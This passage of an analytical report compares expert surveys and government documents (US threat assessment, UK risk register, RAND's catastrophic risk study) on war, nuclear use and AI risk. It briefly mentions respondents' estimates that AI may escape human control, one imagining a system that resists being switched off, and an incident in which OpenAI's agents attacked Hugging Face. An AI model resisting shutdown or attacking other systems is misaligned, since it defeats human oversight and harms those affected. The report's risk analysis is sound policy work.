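| Everyone says 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Everyone says 55% | 100% | 55% |
| 40% of them say 55%, the rest say 5% | 40% | 25% |
| 40% of them say 95%, the rest say 45% | 40% | 65% |

If 40 per cent of respondents expect a world war, the average probability they and the other respondents assign to one could be anywhere from about 20 to about 70 per cent. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing war needs to know the probability, because a 30 per cent chance of a world war would be terrifying even if nobody "expected" one. Participants in forecasting exercises avoid this problem by estimating the probability directly.

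Percentages of respondents are more useful for tracking changes in opinion, provided that similar people answer the same question each year. The share expecting a world war barely changed from 40 per cent the previous year. The share agreeing that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose more clearly, from 50 to 65 to 70 per cent over three successive surveys. The share who strongly agreed was 15 per cent in the first two and 21 per cent in the third. Among those who expected a world war, 43 per cent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 per cent in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East.

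Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence officer who comments on the results for the Atlantic Council, notes that most respondents who expected the United States to remain the strongest military power also expected China to attack Taiwan. He infers that they doubt overall military strength will deter Beijing. He also thinks respondents underestimate the risk in Korea, which only one of them named as the likely starting point of a world war. A year earlier he had called the growing alarm about Taiwan reassuring, because it might persuade Washington and Taipei to prepare. A high share of worried experts can support a hawk's case for arming or an arms controller's case for talks.

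### Why fewer respondents expected nuclear use

The Atlantic Council's results changed most on nuclear weapons. The share of respondents who expected somebody to use one within ten years rose from 37 per cent in one survey to 48 per cent in the next, in late 2024, then fell to 22 per cent in late 2025. The table combines figures from the latest report with those from *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), which had 357 respondents.

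| Expected to use nuclear weapons | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 48% | 22% | −54% |
| Russia | 26% | 15% | −42% |
| North Korea | 24% | 10% | −58% |
| Terrorist groups | 19% | 8% | −58% |
| Israel | 12% | 5% | −58% |
| United States | 5% | 8% | +60% |

Amy Woolf, who used to advise Congress on nuclear weapons, suggests that respondents had become less worried about Russia using them in Ukraine. The timing fits this explanation, since the earlier survey began in the month Russia loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use, and an American push for a peace settlement dominated the news during the later one. But the share naming Russia fell by only 11 points, so a change of mind about Russia alone could account for at most 11 of the 26 points. Russia's share also fell the least, in relative terms, of the four that went down.

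Other events of 2025 may have reassured people. India and Pakistan fought without using nuclear weapons, as did Israel and the United States in their war against Iran. This restraint could help explain the figure for Israel, but it has little to do with North Korea and nothing to do with terrorists.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, since samples of this size would rarely differ by more than 6 or 7 points through random variation. The change in the mix of nationalities doesn't explain much either. The American share of the sample fell from just under 55 per cent to about half, and a five-point shift can move the total by five points at most. The new respondents also weren't generally more optimistic. In both years, a little over 60 per cent thought the world would be worse off in a decade, and more than 80 per cent expected at least one more country to acquire nuclear weapons.

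Aylward and colleagues' suggestion that respondents now see particular actors as less likely to use nuclear weapons mostly restates the result. North Korea, Israel and terrorist groups have little in common, yet the share of respondents naming each fell by 58 per cent. This suggests that something made respondents less willing to name any actor. A new yes-or-no question before the list of countries, for example, could have that effect. Comparing the two questionnaires is a necessary first step before treating the fall as evidence of a change in the world.

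Opinions may also have changed much less than the share of respondents expecting nuclear use. If 26 per cent of respondents lowered their estimates of its likelihood from 55 to 45 per cent, that share would drop from 48 to 22 per cent, but the average estimate would fall by less than three percentage points.

The same arithmetic explains how about 41 per cent of respondents could expect a world war when only 22 per cent expected nuclear use. At least 19 per cent must have expected a world war without also expecting nuclear use, but they could still have thought that such a war would probably turn nuclear. Someone who puts the chance of a world war at 55 per cent, and the chance of it turning nuclear at 60 per cent, arrives at a 33 per cent chance of a nuclear world war. If that person saw little risk of nuclear use in any other way, they would say they expected a world war but not nuclear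 use.

The United States is the exception to the fall. Among the minority who expected nuclear use, 34 per cent thought the United States would be responsible, compared with 60 per cent for Russia and 42 per cent for North Korea. Respondents could name several countries. Woolf thinks Washington's frequent threats of military intervention may have led some respondents to see it as a nuclear danger. The number of people involved is small, about 36 of the 447.

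### American practitioners on AI and China

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sampled people much closer to American policymaking. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and National Security Council directors.

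Fifty-four per cent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 per cent thought it would reduce the risk, and 27 per cent were uncertain. Most of the remaining 12 per cent said the effect would depend on how the two countries used AI, which of them was ahead, and how the strategic balance changed.

The answers show whether people expect the risk to rise or fall, but not by how much. Someone who thinks AI will raise the chance of a clash from 2 to 2.1 per cent counts the same as someone who thinks AI will triple that chance. Respondents were much less sure about war than about escalation. When IST asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32 per cent didn't know, 23 per cent chose new great power conflict, 19 per cent chose more frequent regional conflicts and 15 per cent expected no significant change. At least 31 per cent of the sample therefore thought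 AI would make escalation with China more likely, but did not pick great power conflict as its main effect.

When respondents ranked the dangers of bringing AI into the armed forces, their top concern was decision cycles too fast for human commanders, which 62 per cent put in their top three. Fully autonomous lethal weapons and an adversary's AI eroding American superiority came next. Unintended escalation caused by a faulty algorithm ranked lower, though decisions made too fast for commanders could lead to such escalation.

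The respondents were more supportive of arms control than the American debate about racing might suggest. About 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 per cent were opposed. But they rated international coordination lowest among ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, behind testing, technical safeguards, monitoring and emergency preparation. A person can support negotiations and still doubt that they will achieve much, and several respondents made their support conditional on finding a way to enforce an agreement.

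### Losing control and the risk people would accept

IST also asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Many clustered near the ends of that range, so the median represents few respondents well. A policy suited to a 15 per cent risk might look reckless to someone who put the risk at 75 per cent.

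Respondents may have disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. Some described loss of control as a slow process in which organisations hand over tasks until nobody remembers how to do them. Others may have imagined a system that resists being switched off. Most can't have thought that losing control would necessarily be catastrophic, because only 26 per cent put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe (defined by IST as killing more than 10 million people) before 2050 at 10 per cent or more. A majority thought that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years was below 1 per cent.

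Many of the respondents were probably unused to giving forecasts as numbers. IST asked them for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AGI would have arrived. Each date should be no earlier than the one before, but 17 of the 111 people gave dates in an impossible order, and two more gave them in exactly reverse order.

IST's survey asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The question was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. The largest group, 35 per cent of respondents, said less than 1 per cent. Another 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

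Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk by 2050. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 61 per cent judged the risk to be at or above their own limit. These 34 people made up less than a third of the full sample.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
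| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

Only 25 of the 56 experts put the risk above their limit, so the figures don't support the report when it sometimes claims that most did. The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, such as 1 to 5 per cent, and might have landed on either side if IST had asked for exact numbers. The result is still disturbing, and 25 people with long experience of national security who think their country is accepting too great a risk are worth listening to.

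### The nuclear questions

When IST asked respondents which limits on AI they would propose, 96 per cent chose the rule that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent chose a ban on AI autonomously controlling NC3 systems. Such wide agreement is possible partly because the rule leaves harder questions open, such as what counts as human control.

The optional chapter on nuclear weapons covers some of these harder questions, and its 42 respondents were more divided. On integrating current and near-term AI into NC3, 29 per cent thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, 21 per cent thought they somewhat did, 29 per cent were neutral or had mixed views, and 21 per cent were positive. The half who thought the risks were greater were only 21 people, and even a random sample of 42 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues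 describe the group as mostly defence and weapons experts, but only about 17 people in the whole survey listed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a main area of expertise, so most of the 42 came from other fields.

Respondents' fears closely match the problems of using AI for early warning and crisis advice. When asked to rank the risks that AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, 62 per cent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three. The same share named automation bias under time pressure, and 52 per cent named the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer. Their written comments showed much more worry about accidental nuclear use than about a deliberate attack. In a typical scenario, a false warning during a crisis rushed leaders into a decision.

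The wording may have encouraged this emphasis, because asking about risks to nuclear weapons systems directs attention to malfunctions and away from AI that could help an enemy find submarines and mobile missiles. When IST asked about deterrence more broadly, about 76 per cent of respondents expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 72 per cent were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in NC3 would feed an arms race.

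Respondents' trust in AI depended on the kind of AI and the task. In the comments, several distinguished programs whose reasoning an engineer can trace from generative systems such as language models, and thought the traceable programs might earn some trust. With language models, one wrote, "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", and an operator in a nuclear crisis would have no time to do so. Respondents were willing to rely on current AI for some protective functions, but hardly at all for command authority. Almost none thought the US government was ready to manage AI in nuclear systems.

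Some respondents worried that a weaker nuclear state would build its own automated "dead hand" and that the system would malfunction. This is consistent with the argument that states that doubt they could retaliate have the most reason to automate retaliation. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep humans in control would therefore leave out some of the countries most tempted to give up that control.

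On arms control, 72 per cent of respondents favoured confidence-building measures designed for AI, 62 per cent favoured prohibiting specific uses, and 59 per cent wanted to use AI to verify treaties. Only 26 per cent favoured relying on informal norms alone, and 5 per cent wanted to keep AI out of arms control altogether. In the comments, respondents mentioned verification more than any other benefit, and one hoped that better monitoring would help bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force. Respondents disagreed about whether to build up AI expertise in the American nuclear laboratories or to cap AI's role in decisions, although a government could do both.

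### Risks over one year

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asks experts each November which conflicts are likely in the coming year. More than 600 American foreign policy experts rated 30 scenarios for 2026 on their likelihood and their impact on American interests, according to CFR's *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*.

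CFR reports that respondents gave 28 of the 30 scenarios at least a 50 per cent chance. If those estimates are accurate, at least 14 of the 28 should happen by the end of the year, on average. The number is high partly because of how CFR chose the scenarios. It started with suggestions from the public and kept those it considered most important. Many describe the escalation of an existing conflict, such as the war in Ukraine.

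CFR's experts gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least a 50 per cent chance and rated its impact as high. This doesn't mean they thought a war over Taiwan was as likely as not, because a crisis is a much lower bar than an invasion. They rated an armed confrontation in the South China Sea as unlikely, though very serious if it happened, but Kempkey and colleagues think the risk of a small clash drawing in the great powers is most acute there. The two judgments are easier to reconcile over a longer period. An event with a 10 per cent chance each year has about a 65 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten years, so an expert could reasonably call it unlikely in CFR's survey and expect it in the Atlantic Council's.

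### Opinion outside the United States

The United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report has the broadest sample. Between 19 February and 24 April, about 1,300 people from every region of the world assessed 28 risks. They came from government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations. In the ranking of how soon each risk might occur, large-scale war rose 16 places from the first UN survey in 2024, more than any other risk.

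News reports differ on what the respondents expected. *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that 36 per cent expected large-scale war within one year and 76 per cent within seven. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) gives the same percentages for people who expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of such a war. The second outcome is much easier to meet, because a war between two regional powers that doubled oil and grain prices would affect a significant share of humanity even if no great powers fought each other.

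| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council (Aylward and colleagues) | 447, about half American | Will there be a world war within ten years? | 41% expect one |
| United Nations (Hürriyet Daily News) | About 1,300, worldwide | How soon will much of humanity feel a large-scale war? | 36% within one year, 76% within seven |
| CFR | Over 600 Americans | How likely is a Taiwan crisis in 2026? | At least a 50% chance |
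| IST (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 111, all based in the US | How will AI reshape conflict? | 23% say new great power conflict |

The share of respondents expecting war within ten years in the Atlantic Council survey was little more than half the share expecting it within seven years in the UN survey. If the two surveys had measured the same belief, the ten-year share should have been at least as large. Different respondents and several months of news may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably matters more. The UN asked about likelihood and timing separately, so a respondent who thought a large war quite unlikely could still answer that, if it came, it would come soon.

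The respondents also considered international institutions badly prepared for AI and other frontier technologies, which ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness. But they ranked the failure to deal with climate change as the most important risk overall. In the Atlantic Council's survey, which had far more Americans, 30 per cent named war between major powers as the biggest threat to global prosperity and 17 per cent named climate change. The surveys asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that the prominence of great power war in American surveys depends partly on who answers them.

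These surveys reveal very little about official opinion in China or Russia. The Atlantic Council and the UN may have included some Chinese and Russian respondents, but the headline figures combine their answers with everyone else's. Chinese military studies that warn of faster American targeting and shorter decision times are better evidence of what worries Chinese strategists. But they can't show how common those worries are, because researchers in a military academy don't publish everything they think, and nobody has counted how many readers disagree. This gap is serious because the danger of preventive war depends on what both sides believe, and the best surveys cover only one of them.

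### Who answers, and in what order

Surveys of elites can't easily use random samples, because nobody has a complete list of the people who influence national security policy, and most of them are busy. Organisers recruit through their own contacts instead, and the people who reply probably already care about the subject.

Forecasts of AGI illustrate this selection effect. In the Atlantic Council's sample of general strategists, 58 per cent expected AGI by 2036. In IST's sample, where 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, 80 per cent expected it by 2035. Both surveys defined AGI as roughly human-level ability across the board. IST's survey came about six months later, when faster progress may have shortened people's forecasts, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But people who build careers in AI policy probably do so partly because they believe AI will soon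 be important, and IST acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents such people.

The Future of Life Institute paid for IST's survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST states that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and the respondents don't look like campaigners. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 32 per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent towards speed, and 38 per cent wanted a balance. A funder's interests are more likely to influence the choice of questions. A sponsor worried about losing a race with China might have asked how much risk of Chinese dominance people would accept in return for safer AI.

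The order of the questions and answer options may also have affected the results. Everyone in IST's survey saw the answer options in the same order, and people tend to favour those near the top of a list. Respondents also answered questions about AI threats, superintelligence and catastrophe before those on warfare. This could have made them gloomier about China, but the effect can't be measured from the survey.

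A second CFR survey, on AI and the global order, shows how much the make-up of a sample can matter. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mainly from CFR members. Of those who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America and 3 per cent, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Only 12 per cent worked for a national government, and 41 per cent were 65 or older.

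A small majority of respondents, 54 per cent, expected that dozens of actors, rather than only two or three, would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected only two or three, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those over 65. Without the oldest group, about 57 per cent would have expected this concentration. Younger respondents are more likely to be in office in 2035, though the over-65s may have better judgment. The number of actors matters for the risk of war, because two or three rivals that each hope for a decisive lead have more reason to fear one another's progress than dozens of states with similar systems.

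### AI as a separate danger or a cause of war

Most of these surveys list AI and war separately. The UN counts AI and large-scale war as two of its 28 risks. CFR's conflict survey includes an AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure and a crisis over Taiwan as separate scenarios. The Atlantic Council asks about AGI in one question and world war in another. Among its respondents, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs and 32 per cent a negative one. According to interez.sk, however, 76 per cent also thought that AI would make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human.

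When researchers ask directly about the connection, respondents usually see one. They include the 54 per cent in IST's survey who expect more risk of escalation with China. Brandt and Segal's respondents thought military AI made great power conflict more likely, through loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and hurried decisions. They also expected conflict to affect AI. Fifty-three per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and the same share thought it would fragment the rules governing AI. Respondents saw an agreement between Washington and Beijing as the most likely starting point for binding global rules, but a war would rule out such an agreement.

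The UN's researchers also mapped the links between risks and found the strongest between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war. Respondents thought that disinformation, economic fragmentation and weakening institutions could add to those tensions. AI could contribute to at least disinformation and economic fragmentation, so some of its effect on war may be counted under other risks.

Surveys that list risks separately can therefore make AI look less important to war than respondents believe it is. For example, an official might think the worst thing AI could do is start a war between the United States and China. When the Atlantic Council asked for the biggest threat to global prosperity, 30 per cent of respondents chose war between major powers, and another 14 per cent chose job losses and economic disruption from technologies such as AI. This official would probably choose war, and their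 fear of AI would be counted only in the total for war.

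## How governments assess the risks in official documents

Governments also publish judgments of these risks, mainly in intelligence agencies' threat assessments and emergency planners' risk registers. The rules for expressing likelihood in these documents suit floods and missile tests better than rare events that could kill millions.

### From evidence to a probability word

To reach a judgment, intelligence agencies first collect intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports and published material. Analysts then weigh the evidence, draft a judgment and argue over the wording with other agencies. The main public product in the United States is the Annual Threat Assessment, which is required by law. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with every intelligence agency. The 2026 edition is based on information available up to 14 March, four days before its release (U.S. Intelligence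 Community, 2026).

Congress demanded better standards of analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was one of several that gave levels of confidence without explaining them. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and point out changes from earlier judgments. When they express likelihood, they must use a fixed set of words.

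| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in an estimate is separate from the likelihood being estimated. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate for a foreign missile test because the only evidence is a rumour. The directive forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence because readers may confuse them.

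The scale starts at 1 per cent, so it has no word for a chance of one in a thousand. Its lowest band, "remote", is also very wide for a danger that persists. If the chance of nuclear war were "remote" every year, the chance of at least one war in 30 years would be between 26 and 79 per cent. The directive tells analysts to examine alternatives when an unlikely event could have a high impact, but they would need terms from outside the scale to say how unlikely the event was.

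Analysts may not use the scale much. One analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them followed it. He finds the scale cumbersome and thinks the best intelligence work often happens in a quick email or phone call to an official.

In the 2026 threat assessment, the agencies write that Russia "probably" will keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly. On the official scale, "probably" means 55 to 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Russia breaks the norm without any such change. It is hard to believe the agencies meant this, but a reader can't tell what they did mean. Elsewhere they write that the most dangerous threat from Russia is an escalatory spiral, possibly ending in nuclear exchanges, but they don't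 estimate its likelihood.

### The likelihood and impact grid

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they then estimate its likelihood over two years for malicious acts and five years for other events. A likelihood below 0.2 per cent scores 1, and scores of 2 to 5 start at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent respectively. They also score impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and international order. Outside experts challenge the results.

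Some dangers may never be placed on the grid. According to an older account of the method, published by Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2024) generally wanted evidence before including a risk. The evidence had to show either at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, or that an attacker had the intent and capability and Britain was vulnerable. Nuclear war easily passes this test, but loss of control over AI might not, because there is so little evidence for estimating its likelihood.

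In an example with invented numbers, a country compares four risks over five years. An impact score of 3 means 10 to 100 deaths, 4 means 100 to 1,000, and 5 means more than 1,000. A planner ranks the risks by multiplying their likelihood and impact scores, while a colleague ranks them by expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × impact | Expected deaths |
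|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | 50% | 500 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 250 |
| Pandemic | 10% | 200,000 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 20,000 |
| Terrorist attack | 30% | 50 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 15 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 20 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | 100,000 |

The planner ranks nuclear war last and the colleague ranks it first, mainly because the top band of the impact scale is open-ended and gives 200,000 deaths and 20 million deaths the same score. The planner also multiplies the scores, which makes the error worse. Each step on either scale represents a several-fold increase, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and the planner should add them. If the impact scale also kept rising by one point for every tenfold increase in deaths, the pandemic would score 7 on it and nuclear war 9. Adding the scores would then give both a total of 11, ahead of the heatwave at 9 and the terrorist attack at 8.

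The colleague's method requires a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5, expected deaths would drop to 10,000 and the pandemic would rank first. A grid requires only the right band, and it is meant for people who can do something about heatwaves but very little about nuclear war. The British guide plots the two scores without multiplying them, but its impact scale has the same ceiling.

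The British register's published nuclear entry is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". The UK government's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, from an earlier edition, defines miscalculation as a nuclear strike by a state that wrongly believes it is about to be attacked. The 2026 guide gives the risk a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent and an impact score of 4, lower than the 5 for a failure of Britain's drinking water supply. This ordering makes sense only because the register measures harm to Britain and its interests and leaves out extreme scenarios. Because the United States is an ally, the entry also excludes a nuclear war between the United States and China or Russia.

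Even so, a 1 to 5 per cent chance is not small. If it covers five years and stays constant, the chance over 30 years is between 6 and 26 per cent. If officials treat a mistaken strike as malicious and use the two-year period, the 30-year chance is between 14 and 54 per cent.

### The assessment Congress ordered

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and sets no minimum number of deaths. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of such events over the next 30 years. The assessment had to estimate likelihood and consequences separately, estimate the cumulative risk, and forecast whether the risk would rise or fall over ten years.

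The report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. The department commissioned it from a research centre that RAND operates, and published it around the end of October 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards. The last column of the table converts the assessment's figures to the law's 30-year period, assuming that the risk stays constant.

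| Hazard | Likelihood in the assessment's summary | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet | Once in about 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Supervolcano | 0.0067% a year | 0.2% |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | – |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | – |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Negligible to over 38% |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | – |

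The most precise figures are for hazards that people don't cause. Geologists can count past eruptions, but a political leader can change the risk of nuclear war within days. Willis and colleagues understand the consequences of nuclear war much better than its likelihood. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and they do not rule out extinction through ecological damage. They find little evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to compensate. They decline to give a probability because it depends on choices people have yet to make about AI safety and use.

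The law requires estimates of individual threats only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". It makes no such exception for the cumulative risk, yet the summary contains no total. Omitting it is defensible, because adding an unknown figure for AI to a range as wide as the one for nuclear war would produce a nearly meaningless number. But Congress still lacks the figure it asked for, and officials can't use the assessment to decide whether a dollar does more good against nuclear war or pandemics.

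Willis and colleagues write that AI amplifies existing catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, and they count interactions among the hazards as one of four factors that govern how the risks change. But their list of remedies treats each hazard separately, which leaves out a trade-off between them. The remedies for nuclear war include missile defences and counterforce strikes to limit damage. AI that made such strikes more effective might save lives once a war had begun, but it could also make a frightened rival quicker to launch.

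*Global existential risks* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, reports critics' view that most familiar existential risks are too improbable or distant to deserve much money, and that governments should concentrate on present problems such as inequality. These critics make an exception for large-scale nuclear war. The unit, whose work is not official policy, thought that accidental escalation to such a war seemed more likely after Russia invaded Ukraine than at any time since the Soviet collapse. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against spending on AI risk than against spending on nuclear risk. It weakens if AI makes nuclear war more likely, because spending on AI risk could also reduce nuclear risk.

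The mandate was still in the US Code in June 2025. It requires a new report every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. It also requires the department to expand federal emergency plans to cover feeding, sheltering and protecting civilians in a catastrophe. A ten-year cycle is adequate for volcanoes but too slow for AI, and the 2024 assessment already predates the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The assessment also has limited authority, because its findings do not necessarily represent the department's opinion.

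### AI and nuclear weapons in the latest documents

The US agencies discuss AI under "technological challenges" in the 2026 threat assessment. They call it a defining technology of the century, describe its use in recent wars to influence targeting, and insist that humans keep control of the machines. They discuss nuclear weapons a few pages later, under weapons of mass destruction. Neither section mentions both AI and nuclear weapons.

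The agencies describe most of the elements of a link between AI and nuclear risk. They expect AI and commercial satellite images to help many armed forces watch and target an enemy in real time. They report that Moscow sees American long-range precision weapons and future missile defences as threats to its nuclear deterrent, and that Chinese officials probably fear that the planned Golden Dome missile shield will make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. They also use the idea of a security dilemma to argue that better American satellites will probably push rivals towards new weapons and riskier strategies. They don't apply the same reasoning to America's lead in AI, which they describe as an advantage that drives other powers to build competing systems.

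The assessment deals mainly with the coming year, which may partly explain the omission, since AI's effects on second strike could take much longer to appear. But it also includes a projection to 2035, in which the agencies expect the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland, with nuclear or conventional warheads, to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000.

The short period also explains why the assessment appears to conflict with the surveys. The agencies judge that China's leaders have no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, while 70 per cent of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected China to use force within ten years. Both could be right because the survey covers a longer period. A critique in The National Interest (2026) praises the assessment's treatment of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but faults it for hedging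 on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis.

Politics may affect what goes into such a document, although the directive on analytic standards forbids it. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the agencies gave AI a much larger role than in 2024 and 2025, but dropped any meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference. The Trump administration had been dismantling federal work on disinformation at the time, which suggests a political motive but doesn't prove that anyone ordered the change. The omission also matters for nuclear risk, because AI could mislead a leader during a crisis, for example through a convincing fake video.

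Britain separates these risks by timescale. The risk register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as a nuclear strike. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks in seven themes, and the government treats the evolving effects of AI as chronic. This division could have separated AI from nuclear war completely, but a rule in the 2026 guide is meant to prevent that. Whenever officials update the register, those responsible for an acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it and make it worse. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI makes faster and easier to launch. If officials applied the rule properly to nuclear miscalculation, they would have to work out how AI affects warning and crisis decisions.

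British officials also use scenarios, which do not require a probability estimate. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to help policymakers plan for several possible futures, though it is not a statement of policy.

An arms control white paper, such as the one China issued in November 2025, is meant to persuade other governments. It can show what China wants them to believe and accept, but it is weak evidence of how likely Chinese officials privately think war is.

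### Do separate offices miss the links?

Critics often say that governments assess war, nuclear weapons and AI in separate offices and so overlook how one makes another more likely. Suppose a nuclear office puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.5 per cent, assuming that AI changes nothing, and an AI office puts the yearly chance of AI disasters other than nuclear war at 0.5 per cent. If AI actually raises the chance of nuclear war by half, neither office has counted the extra 0.25 percentage points, and the true risk is a quarter higher than their two estimates combined.

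Some evidence supports the criticism. A UK Parliament committee that examined Britain's National Security Strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security, and doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight was strong enough. In the United States, the 2022 Act lists many officials who must help assess catastrophic risk, including the heads of NASA and the Geological Survey. The list omits the Director of National Intelligence, whose office produces the annual threat assessment, but the Homeland Security Secretary may add other officials, so the Director may still be included in practice.

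But the same list brings together the National Security Adviser, the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House science office, rather than leaving each to work separately. The US threat assessment also draws on every intelligence agency. The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) claims to bring together work on defence, intelligence, resilience and AI. Bringing work together in a strategy is easier than analysing how its parts interact, and the committee's findings suggest that the British effort is incomplete.

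RAND's project, whose staffing is public, had two researchers covering AI, two others covering nuclear war, and another group working on themes common to all six hazards. Its report still identified AI as amplifying nuclear risk. The US agencies worked on a joint document but didn't make that connection in either relevant section. Putting AI and nuclear specialists together therefore seems to matter less than giving someone the job of examining the link.

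Governments know that the risks are connected, so the criticism is more accurate if it means that official documents cover the connection in too little depth. RAND's summary asserts the connection without estimating its size, and the British guide requires officials to examine it but does not publish their findings about nuclear weapons.

### What classified work might contain

Governments publish only part of this work. The National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information in a classified setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the assessment behind Britain's register as internal and classified. The register also omits some highly sensitive areas, according to its guide. An entry from an earlier edition, the UK government's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, withholds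 the risk's position on the grid and mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. An older RAND method for ranking American homeland security risks also has a companion volume that is not public.

A study of how AI might expose submarines or confuse a warning system would be among the first things a government classified, because it would reveal weaknesses in the government's own forces or its plans against another country's. The absence of such studies from public documents is therefore only weak evidence that they don't exist. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a study exists, and that a government with one would keep it out of public documents 90 per cent of the time. Finding no trace of it in those documents should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 47 per cent.

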